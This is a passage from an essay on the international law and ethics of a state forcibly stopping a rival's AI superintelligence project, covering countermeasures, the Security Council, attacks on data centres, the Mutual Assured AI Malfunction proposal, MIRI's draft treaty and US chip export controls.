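Some of B's options need no special justification. The ICJ held that a state may end trade with another unless a treaty or another legal duty forbids it. The general American embargo on Nicaragua violated the two countries' treaty of friendship, but the court did not find that a 90% cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota defeated the treaty's purpose. So B may stop selling chips to A as long as it hasn't promised to supply them.

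B might also want to take steps that would normally be illegal, such as freezing A's assets in breach of a treaty. International law allows this as a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act that responds to an earlier unlawful act by the other state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed rules on countermeasures in 2001. Under these rules, a countermeasure must be intended to make the other state comply with its duties, and it must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The responding state must usually give notice, and it may not use force.

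B can't take countermeasures against A merely for building a lawful system. But states must take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't seriously harm other countries, and B could argue that A had already broken this duty if it let a developer run a grave risk of losing control of its system. This argument is plausible but untested for AI. It also concerns accidents rather than dominance, so B's right to countermeasures would end if A made the project safe, even if A was still about to become dominant.

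A state can make a *plea of necessity* even if A has done nothing wrong. Under the 2001 rules, a state may break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and doesn't seriously damage another state's essential interests. The state can't use the plea if it helped cause the situation. Hungary made this plea after abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube because of environmental fears. In 1997 the ICJ accepted that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain to arrive, but it rejected Hungary's plea, partly because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways.

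B would face the same objections, and A would add that B had helped cause the peril by racing against A. Necessity also can't excuse violating a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart. In 1986 the ICJ quoted the Commission's view that the Charter's ban on force is a conspicuous example of such a rule. At best, necessity could excuse a broken trade agreement or perhaps a limited cyber operation.

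The legal status of cyber operations depends largely on their effects. If B's malware burned out A's chips, most lawyers would probably call that a use of force, as many did when the Stuxnet worm wrecked Iranian centrifuges. If the malware only corrupted a training run and damaged no machines, it might not count as force. It could still violate A's sovereignty, but Lubin notes that states dispute how sovereignty applies to cyber operations. Britain denies that a separate rule protects sovereignty in cyberspace, while France insists that one does.

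Sabotage might also violate the ban on intervention, which protects a state's freedom to make certain choices without coercion. According to the ICJ, these include the choice of a political, economic and social system. If B ruined A's training runs until A gave up its project, this would look a lot like coercion. Secretly sabotaging a single run without making any demand is harder to classify.

So even bloodless sabotage would probably be unlawful unless A had first acted unlawfully, although some respectable lawyers would disagree. The legal classification of the sabotage also affects how A may respond. The ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. If B's sabotage falls short of that, A may take countermeasures but may not bomb B. The United States has long rejected this distinction and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. B would therefore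 need to know which view A's government takes.

### The Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council may act once it finds a threat to the peace, and its orders bind all members. Unlike a single state, it doesn't have to wait for an armed attack, or even a violation of law. From 2006 it required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which Iran insisted it had a right to pursue. The Council could likewise order A to stop its training run and authorise force if A refused.

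In 2004 a High-level Panel appointed by the UN secretary-general recommended this route for prevention. The panel accepted that a state may strike an enemy whose attack is imminent, but said that a state with good arguments and good evidence for acting earlier should take them to the Council. It thought the world contained too many perceived threats for any state to have a right of preventive attack on its own authority, because allowing one state to act this way would allow all of them to. Luban gives much the same reason for the ban.

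The panel also proposed five tests for the Council to apply before authorising force: the seriousness of the threat, the purpose of the force, last resort, proportionality and the balance of consequences. These are close to the just war criteria, so B would have to make most of the same case to the Council that it would need to justify force morally.

Security Council authorization would be difficult to get because any of the five permanent members can veto enforcement measures, even measures against itself. The permanent members include the United States and China, the two countries most likely to lead in AI. If A were a smaller state, it might still have a permanent member as an ally.

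The panel argued that if the Council refuses a state's request and the threat isn't imminent, there is by definition still time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, and the state can return to the Council later. This is a good answer for most threats, including a slow nuclear programme, but it works badly against a permanent advantage, which might be in place before the Council met again.

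The law therefore leaves a real gap. If A is a permanent member, makes no threats and is truly about to gain irreversible dominance, B has no lawful way to stop it by force. But closing the gap would mean accepting the general permission that the panel and Luban warn against. (A treaty could give states authority to stop AI projects in advance, but only among those that had agreed to it.)

### When a data centre is a lawful target

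The law of armed conflict, a separate body of law, governs how states fight once a war has begun. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, and recent events in the Gulf showed how it applies to data centres.

At the start of the 2026 war, Iran fired drones and missiles at several neighbouring countries. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of deliberate attacks on commercial data centres in a military operation. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* cautions that the drone in Bahrain may have been aimed at something else. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and service was still disrupted eleven days later.

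Under the accepted definition, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. Just Security applies this definition to data centres. A centre qualifies if it runs targeting software, processes military intelligence or is training a military AI system. An Amazon data centre doesn't qualify just because Amazon has a contract with the Pentagon, since the particular building must serve the armed forces or be about to. Having trained a model in the past isn't enough either, because destroying the centre wouldn't affect the finished model.

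An attacker who doubts whether a building is civilian must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. If that was their purpose, they were unlawful, because an attacker has to know a target's role before striking it. No public evidence shows that any military was using these centres.

The law is harder to apply to a building whose servers support both an army and a hospital. Just Security describes two views. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a target, and that the attacker needn't count damage to the civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that damage to those servers still counts when the attacker weighs civilian harm against military advantage. Under both views, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths outside the building,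 such as those caused by a hospital losing a critical service, but may ignore inconvenience.

Moffet and Travers take a stricter view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They consider attacks on data centres generally unlawful and the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. They think American and Israeli strikes on at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March may also have been unlawful. They argue that such attacks may be indiscriminate because a drone can't pick out the military servers in a shared building. Their view seems too strict as a general rule, because the law has long allowed attacks on factories and bridges that civilians also use. But they are right that the civilian harm may be very large and will be hard for an attacker to predict. Like UNIDIR, they raise the possibility that states must keep military and civilian data centres physically apart.

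If A and B were already at war, B could lawfully attack a centre where A was training a system to find B's submarines, provided that the expected civilian harm wasn't excessive. A centre training a medical model would be protected, even if B feared what A might later do with the model, because a speculative military use doesn't make a building a target. UNIDIR also asks, without answering, whether the staff of a shared centre could lose their protection by taking a direct part in the fighting.

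The Gulf strikes are not a precedent for preventive attack. They took place during a war, and Iran said that the data centres were already supporting its enemy's military operations, not that Amazon or its host countries were about to become dominant. Just Security also leaves aside whether Iran could lawfully use force against the Emirates and Bahrain, because the Charter governs that question. If B bombed A's data centre in peacetime, the bombing itself would start the war. Even if B chose a legitimate military target and harmed no civilians, it would still have violated Article 2(4).

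## Proposals to stop AI projects by force

Under current law, B may not bomb A's data centre merely because A is about to become dominant. Some AI researchers expect states to attack such projects anyway, and others want states to have the right to do so as a last resort. One proposal would let each state decide for itself when a rival has gone too far. Another is a draft treaty whose members would agree in advance on what to forbid and who may enforce the ban.

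### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The first proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They predict that states will sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it is complete, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system and will endanger everyone if it loses control. A government that expects sabotage therefore has less reason to begin. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

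The trigger is a project that threatens to upset the balance of power. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. Suppose one system did world-class research at 100 times human speed and its owner ran 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

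The responses form an escalation ladder. A state would start with spying, then secretly interfere with the project, then launch open cyberattacks, and only after that consider physical attacks on data centres. The highest step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. If both sides know the ladder in advance, A is less likely to mistake a limited attack for the start of a war, and it has several chances to back down.

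Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Nobody can currently defend a large data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime. States therefore need only a shared understanding of how vulnerable their projects are, not a treaty. But the three also want governments to make the arrangement safer by building data centres far from cities, admitting inspectors and agreeing not to fortify their projects. They compare the agreement not to fortify to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

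A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state following MAIM attacks a project that has not yet harmed anyone. This difference matters a great deal for MAIM's legitimacy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls such attacks pre-emption and compares them to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but they are prevention if the targeted actor is not preparing an attack.

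Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a state would be justified in sabotaging a rival's bid for AI dominance. To critics who called threats of sabotage coercive, they reply that pursuing total dominance is itself coercive and could even count as an act of war, so the state would be acting in self-defence to preserve some balance of power. They add that states can't rely on a rival's assurances, since Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

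This is very close to Bacon's assumption that neighbours mean harm, and Walzer's objection applies here too. Calling A's project a bid for complete power assumes what B needs to find out. Current law would not count an attack on the project as self-defence either.

MAIM also lets one mistaken government stop a harmless project. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. The belief doesn't have to be justified, whereas Dipert asked what a state would be justified in believing. Suppose five rivals are watching a harmless project and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If they make their mistakes independently, there is about a 41% chance that at least one will attack.

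### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS review of the debate, separates the claim that states will behave in this way from the claim that they should. For simplicity he treats the United States as the leader in AI and China as the country that would sabotage it. The prediction then depends on three premises, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

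1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. Delaney doubts the first premise partly because many influential people in China are sceptical that today's kind of AI model can lead to superintelligence. China might also hold back because it feared retaliation or hoped to catch up by copying American models. On the third premise, he thinks the American public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than achieving dominance, but hawks might regard any concession as weakness. China could make backing down easier for the United States by offering to limit its own AI development.

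The other 75% includes some very dangerous outcomes. On Delaney's numbers, there is a 42% chance that China attacks and causes a serious delay, and in two out of five of those cases the United States does not back down. That leaves about a 17% chance that China attacks successfully and the United States carries on anyway, which could turn a limited attack into a major war. These figures are rough because the premises affect one another. Chinese leaders are less likely to attack if they expect the United States to fight back, and American leaders who expect to back down may never race, or may try to race in secret.

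In Delaney's view, whether states *should* follow MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help developers keep control of their systems, and whether a future shared between the two powers would be better than one dominated by the United States. Suppose that an unrestrained American race has a 50% chance of ending well and a negotiated slowdown has an 80% chance. If three attacks in five lead to a slowdown and the other two lead to a ruinous war, an attack gives a 48% chance of a good outcome, slightly worse than letting the race continue. If instead three lead to a slowdown, one leads to a ruinous war, and one is followed by the race resuming, the chance is 58%, so a modest change in the risk of escalation can reverse the answer.

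### Whether the threat would work

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no event as hard to mistake as a nuclear attack. One actor could add some chips, make its next training run slightly larger and hand a few more research tasks to AI, and its rival would never have an obvious reason to attack this month rather than last month. For example, a rival could see Anthropic's recent acceleration as the beginning of an intelligence recursion or as the work of a company with good software tools.

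David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thinks that fully automated research is too late a trigger for intervention. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, he warns that the last steps might happen faster than a rival could detect and respond to them. An earlier trigger is hard to define, because a model that is better at programming in general is usually better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and its abilities can keep improving after training.

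Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. B is supposed to gain access to A's data centres by threatening sabotage. But a threat to act when A crosses a line is only credible if B can tell when A has crossed it, which requires the inspections. B could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to the project, but A would regard that as blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most forecasts, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find the exact threshold. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. As a last resort, a rival can use a small act of sabotage to show A that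 it has gone too far.

Vague limits may well deter, but they are a poor basis for a right to attack. Hackers who black out a country's power grid know what they have done, even if they don't know how they will be punished. A's developer might cross B's line without knowing it, because the line depends on B's private estimate of A's progress. The comparison with law also leaves out the role of a judge who is independent of both sides and hears the defendant before deciding whether they acted reasonably. B would decide A's case alone and then carry out the attack itself.

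Sabotage might also achieve very little. Abecassis estimates that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both keep advancing, but more slowly. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Even successful attacks on data centres might not help for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better algorithms and chips to make huge data centres unnecessary eventually.

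The threat of sabotage alone may be too weak to deter A. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that A loses its project whether B sabotages it or A gives in. Suppose success would be worth 100 to A and continuing costs 5. A gains on average by continuing if it has more than a 5% chance of escaping sabotage. If B also threatens to inflict a further loss of 45 whenever it catches A, that threshold rises to about 34%. To deter A, B may therefore have to threaten factories, power stations or other targets unrelated to the project. This would make the crisis more dangerous and harm people who have even less to do with A's project than the guards at the data centre.

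Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if A did not give up. A would have to spend money on protection, and might choose safer methods of development to avoid provoking an attack. If A fortified its project and refused all negotiation, its opponents would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could consider stronger measures.

A's refusal to negotiate would be reasonable evidence of aggressive intent, as Vattel thought. Fortification is much weaker evidence, because a peaceful A would also want to protect its data centre from a state that had threatened to destroy it. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20% chance that A is aggressive, and that an aggressive A would fortify its project 90% of the time and a peaceful one 60% of the time. Seeing the fortifications should raise B's estimate only to 27%. B would be seriously mistaken to treat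 A's response to B's threats as the manifest intent that Walzer requires.

The risk of escalation could also deter a state from acting against a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the chance of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Mazarr thinks the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, and that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses this. In his view, two states that had each promised to strike first would be nearly paranoid about each other, and a misread signal could start a war.

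Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. States would fear a rival's superintelligence even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it had no hope of sabotaging the leader. A ladder of limited responses would give it other options. This is a fair reply to part of the criticism, but a public doctrine of striking first also gives A a reason to hide its work and finish quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the higher risk of nuclear war. They add that if developers learn to protect their projects from cyberattacks, rivals may have only missiles left to threaten them with.

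Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence, keep up in AI, and disperse and protect its infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient, whereas MAIM depends on keeping it vulnerable. Mazarr's plan suits the future he expects, in which AI advances gradually and unevenly and no single moment gives anyone dominance. If A could gain a permanent lead within months, B would have a strong reason to break its promise, and A's well-protected data centres would give B another reason to act early.

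### Making the attacker answerable

Even if MAIM worked as a deterrent, A would have no way to challenge B's evidence before an attack, or to obtain a remedy if B turned out to be wrong. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane try to solve this problem for preventive force in general. They begin from the human rights of all people, so a death in A counts as much as a death in B. They conclude that preventive force can be justified only within a system of rules and institutions that protects vulnerable countries from unjustified attack and also avoids unacceptable risks from doing nothing.

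Their scheme holds states accountable both before and after the use of force, whether they propose an attack or oppose it. B, for example, might have to present its evidence to other governments and agree in advance to accept an impartial inquiry. After an attack, the inquiry would examine A's records and the remains of its system. If the project had been harmless, B would have to compensate A. If other states had blocked the attack and A had then overpowered B, those states would have to answer for it.

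The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows why accountability after a preventive attack matters. The United States presented its evidence to the Security Council beforehand, but when the main claims proved false, no institution could hold the American government accountable. A government that expects to be held accountable for a false alarm has a much stronger reason to check its sources.

MAIM does badly by this standard. Inspections could improve B's evidence, but each state remains free to act on its own judgement and in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja count it as an advantage that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter A even if A could never identify the saboteur. But nobody can demand the evidence used to justify sabotaging a training run, or claim compensation for it, without knowing who was responsible.

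The philosopher Steven Lee's *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) disputed Buchanan and Keohane's argument, and they published a reply. Even if their argument survives Lee's criticism, their accountability scheme doesn't remove Walzer's objection. Good procedures would prevent many attacks on harmless projects, but they wouldn't make the guards at a dangerous project liable to be killed.

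### Protective action under a treaty

The most detailed plan for an agreed right to take preventive action is MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that people will lose control of superintelligence, though they think a halt would also reduce the risk that someone uses it to dominate others. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. They would supervise smaller runs of more than 10²² operations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty.

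Article XII of the draft authorises any member to take protective action, meaning measures to stop the development or deployment of superintelligence, with force as a last resort. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, may recommend protective action after finding a violation, but members don't have to wait for the Council.

The acting state needs "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out, or about to carry out, activities that aim at superintelligence and break the treaty's rules. This test could be hard to apply. Suppose A has joined the treaty and secretly trains a medical model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A has clearly broken the limit, but it would deny aiming at superintelligence. B might answer that a run of that size is dangerous whatever its purpose. Under Article XII, B would decide first whether the test was met, and the Council would review that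 decision only afterwards.

The draft treaty is more permissive than Walzer's test in that B would not have to show that A meant to injure anyone, although A's secret run would fall under his exception for broken limits. The treaty would give B a kind of evidence that MAIM can't reliably provide, because A would know the limit and would have promised not to exceed it.

Under the draft, B's protective action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, B must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage the project, seize chips, or use military force against hardware and facilities. It may not use the treaty as an excuse to conquer territory or change A's government. At the start, or as soon as security permits, B must publish its purpose, targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition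 certifies that the dangerous work has ended.

Some of these limits are weak. B must minimise harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", although the separate rule of proportionality might still forbid an attack that would cut off a hospital. The draft bans permanent but not temporary occupation, which can last a long time. An exception for emergencies could also become the normal route, because a state worried enough to bomb a data centre will usually think time is short.

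Scher and colleagues try to make waiting more attractive by setting short deadlines. If B raised a concern, A would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council called for an inspection, A would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. An inspection would let B check its alarm against a second source, and it would be better than another spy because A could answer questions and show its records.

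Under Article XII, members also agree not to treat measured protective action as a provocation or retaliate for it. If A kept this promise, the greatest danger in MAIM, that limited sabotage leads to war, would be much smaller. But a government that has secretly broken the treaty to gain dominance might break this promise too.

### Reviewing protective action

Article XII is a clear improvement on MAIM by Buchanan and Keohane's standard. B would have to admit what it had done and explain it in public. The Executive Council would review each action. If it found that B had acted unnecessarily, disproportionately or against the wrong target, it could demand extra monitoring, make B give up chips, call for sanctions, or even recommend protective action against B.

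But the United States and China would be the judges, and they are also the members most able to attack. Inspections and amendments require the consensus of the Council. If reviews also required consensus, either country could block a finding against itself. The public statement has to identify the activities and assets that B attacked but doesn't have to include the evidence. Article XII also provides no compensation for a state attacked because of a mistake, which McMahan would require even if B had acted reasonably.

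An independent panel could fix much of this if its members came from neither the attacking state nor the target and had access to both states' records. B could deposit money or chips with a third party before acting, so that compensation didn't depend on B's goodwill. The panel could also examine any state that had blocked an inspection of a project that later proved dangerous, since Buchanan and Keohane want opponents of force to be accountable too.

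The Baruch Plan of 1946 dealt with great powers' control over enforcement differently, by barring permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect states that broke its rules. Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations for the American government, proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic activities everywhere, with swift punishment for violators. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping the veto. Most members of the United Nations were then friendlier to the United States, so Soviet leaders had good reason to expect to lose important votes.

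Article XII requires no vote before an attack, so nobody could use a veto to protect a violator or to prevent a mistaken attack. The Baruch Plan would have relied on a collective decision, which is better for accountability but requires each great power to accept that others might vote to punish it. The Soviet Union would not accept this in 1946, and there is little sign that the United States or China would accept it now.

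One compromise would be to require stricter procedures for more harmful actions. A member could disable chips or interrupt a training run on its own judgement, subject to review and compensation, because such damage is usually repairable. An attack likely to kill people would need prior approval from a panel in which neither the attacker nor the target had a vote. This might delay action by days in an emergency, but under the draft, members should ordinarily exhaust sanctions and diplomacy first, and the panel could examine the evidence during that time.

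### What consent adds

If A has signed the treaty, B can point out that A agreed to enforcement, which B could not do under MAIM. A knew the limit, accepted other states' right to enforce it, and gained the same right against them. If every member has stopped its own dangerous projects, B also avoids Hendrickson's complaint about the nuclear powers, that they demanded a sacrifice they refused to make themselves.

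Consent also gives B some authority to act for others, which a group of hackers would lack. Treaty members would have authorized one another to act, at least against their own projects.

Some states have already agreed in advance to allow intervention. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Buchanan and Keohane's *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* considers arrangements of this kind as a supplement to the Security Council. A government that accepts one limits its own future choices to protect against what it or a successor might do.

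Cyprus shows how a treaty that permits intervention can go wrong. When it became independent in 1960, it signed a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited this treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. Lawyers still dispute whether the treaty allowed force at all, and Turkish troops have never left. The limits in Article XII on purpose and duration are therefore important, but someone other than the attacker would have to enforce them.

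A's consent also can't waive everyone's rights. A government can give up its own claim against interference with its data centres, but it has much less authority to let foreign aircraft kill its night guards, who have not agreed to anything and may not know that the project is illegal. Consent therefore does most to justify sabotage that hurts nobody, which was already the easiest kind of action to defend. For lethal attacks, B would still have to meet McMahan's conditions for liability or necessity. Consent might not settle the legal question either, because the Charter's ban on force is a peremptory norm and lawyers could disagree about whether A's earlier consent still counts if its government objects at the time of the attack.

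It also matters how freely states consent and what they consent to. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join because of US and Chinese influence, with benefits for members and, where necessary, economic sanctions on states that refuse. Ordinary bargaining between states also involves a good deal of pressure, so this doesn't make their consent worthless. A more serious problem is that the Executive Council could amend the treaty without the other members' agreement. A small state might accept a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations and later find that the Council had lowered the limit or widened the grounds for using force.

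That state could leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to remove its large groups of chips from its territory or make them permanently unusable, and it would still be subject to protective action after it left. Withdrawal has to be restricted in some way, because otherwise A could leave before starting a forbidden project. But if two governments can change the rules and no other state can escape them, the other members' original consent counts for less over time. A republican would probably call this domination by the Council, unless other states had a real share in its decisions.

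### States that never signed

Suppose state D refuses to join and starts a training run ten times larger than the limit. Article XII allows members to act against non-members on the same grounds. But under ordinary treaty law, an agreement creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave its members no right to bomb India's reactors. D's run is not a breach, so Walzer's exception for broken limits does not apply.

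Article XII presents such action as self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, on the ground that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. This claim is very doubtful under existing law, because D has neither attacked anyone nor prepared to. The members of a treaty can't expand their rights against D by agreement among themselves.

They could argue instead that D's conduct is dangerous in itself. A drunk driver can't escape responsibility by saying he never agreed to the traffic laws. If D is recklessly exposing other countries to a catastrophe, it may be liable to have its chips disabled. But then the justification comes from the danger, and would have been just as strong before anyone signed the treaty.

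The treaty could still make the members' case more convincing. They would have stopped their own projects, so they could not gain by removing a competitor and taking its place. Their evidence might also be better. Dipert suggested showing the evidence to like-minded governments, but the United States and China are rivals with large intelligence services and good reason to distrust each other. If both independently concluded that D was close to building superintelligence, their agreement would be more persuasive than agreement between allies, unless they just shared a wish to keep D weak.

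D could fairly question that wish, because the two leading AI powers would be freezing AI development while they were ahead, and would keep their nuclear weapons and most of the world's chips. D's complaint would be stronger if they had offered it no vote and no dependable access to the benefits of existing AI, and weaker if it had rejected a real share in the Council and independent review of any force against it. Even then, D would not have consented, and Kant denied that states may force one another into a common legal order.

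Scher and colleagues cite the treatment of North Korea as a precedent for action against a state outside a treaty. North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council still imposed sanctions on it. But the sanctions were based on the UN Charter rather than on that treaty. North Korea had accepted the Charter, which obliges members to carry out the Council's binding decisions.

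A Security Council resolution could also bind D. With the United States and China already in the coalition, only Britain, France or Russia could veto a resolution that ordered D to stop and authorised force if it refused. The draft treats an appeal to the Council as one of several possible steps before protective action, and allows members to skip it when time is short. For states that never signed, the Council should be the normal source of authority, because it is the only one on the list that D has already accepted. If a permanent member vetoed the resolution, the coalition could still refuse to sell chips to D and could offer it better terms for joining. An attack would need the same justification that B needs against A, based on evidence that people outside the coalition could examine.

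## Legal checks that use no force

The last-resort condition requires B to consider legal measures before it attacks, but a measure counts as an alternative only if it can work before A's system is finished. B's main legal power is over what its own companies sell. A's government can do much more, and B can ask it to act.

### Export controls on AI chips

If A's developer needs chips from B, B can refuse to supply them. The United States has done this to China since October 2022, and that policy is the best available test of peaceful prevention.

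The official purpose of the US export controls has shifted. In 2023 it was to limit China's military modernisation, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. In January 2026 the bureau relaxed its policy on the H200, a fairly advanced Nvidia chip, by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Exporters may ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as they ship to American customers.

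This purpose makes the controls harder to defend as prevention. B's complaint against A was that A might become too powerful to resist. A policy of staying ahead protects the United States from a dominant China, but it gives China the same complaint against the United States.

In November 2026 the bureau restricted access to rented computing power. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) explains that Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies based in China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that linked centres count together towards that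 amount. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of smuggling.

The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, 750 of them would reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty in less than six weeks. A leading developer uses far more chips, but 750 are enough for serious work.

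The same rule formally rescinded an unenforced Biden-era regulation, including its control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are much easier to smuggle than chips.

### How well the controls work

Chips have been smuggled too. According to an American indictment described by Anews, smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummies, so that the real servers could go to China unnoticed. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. The firm also estimates, according to the same summary, that the November rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion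 of cloud business.

It is harder to estimate how many months the controls have delayed Chinese developers, because nobody can observe what they would have built with more chips. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that tighter chip controls, together with limits on copying American models, could widen the gap between the two countries' best models through 2027. Tao also quotes Chinese analysts who expect faster adoption of domestic chips. Both predictions could be right, in which case the controls would work for a while and then become much less effective.

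The government can impose export controls quickly and reverse them easily, but outsiders have little chance to contest them. The November rule took effect three days after its announcement, while the public has until 18 January 2027 to comment. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual notice and comment, and from most review by the courts. The government can suspend a rule whenever it likes, which restores access to chips but does not make up for the months without it. In November 2025, it suspended for a year a rule that extended restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), as part of a trade truce in which China suspended some of its own controls on rare earths.

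### China's objections and the security exception

China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and interfering in trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and it threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it suppressed China's high-tech industries (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*).

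The complaint about other countries has some merit, because the November rule goes beyond withholding a state's own chips from a rival and also restricts whom a Malaysian data centre may serve. The United States has said it may impose import restrictions, among other measures, on countries that tolerate evasion. The complaint about suppression is harder to dismiss than it was in 2023, because the bureau now says openly that it wants to preserve American superiority.

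Whether the controls are lawful depends on trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods, generally forbids members from banning exports to one another. Article XXI makes an exception for action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations".

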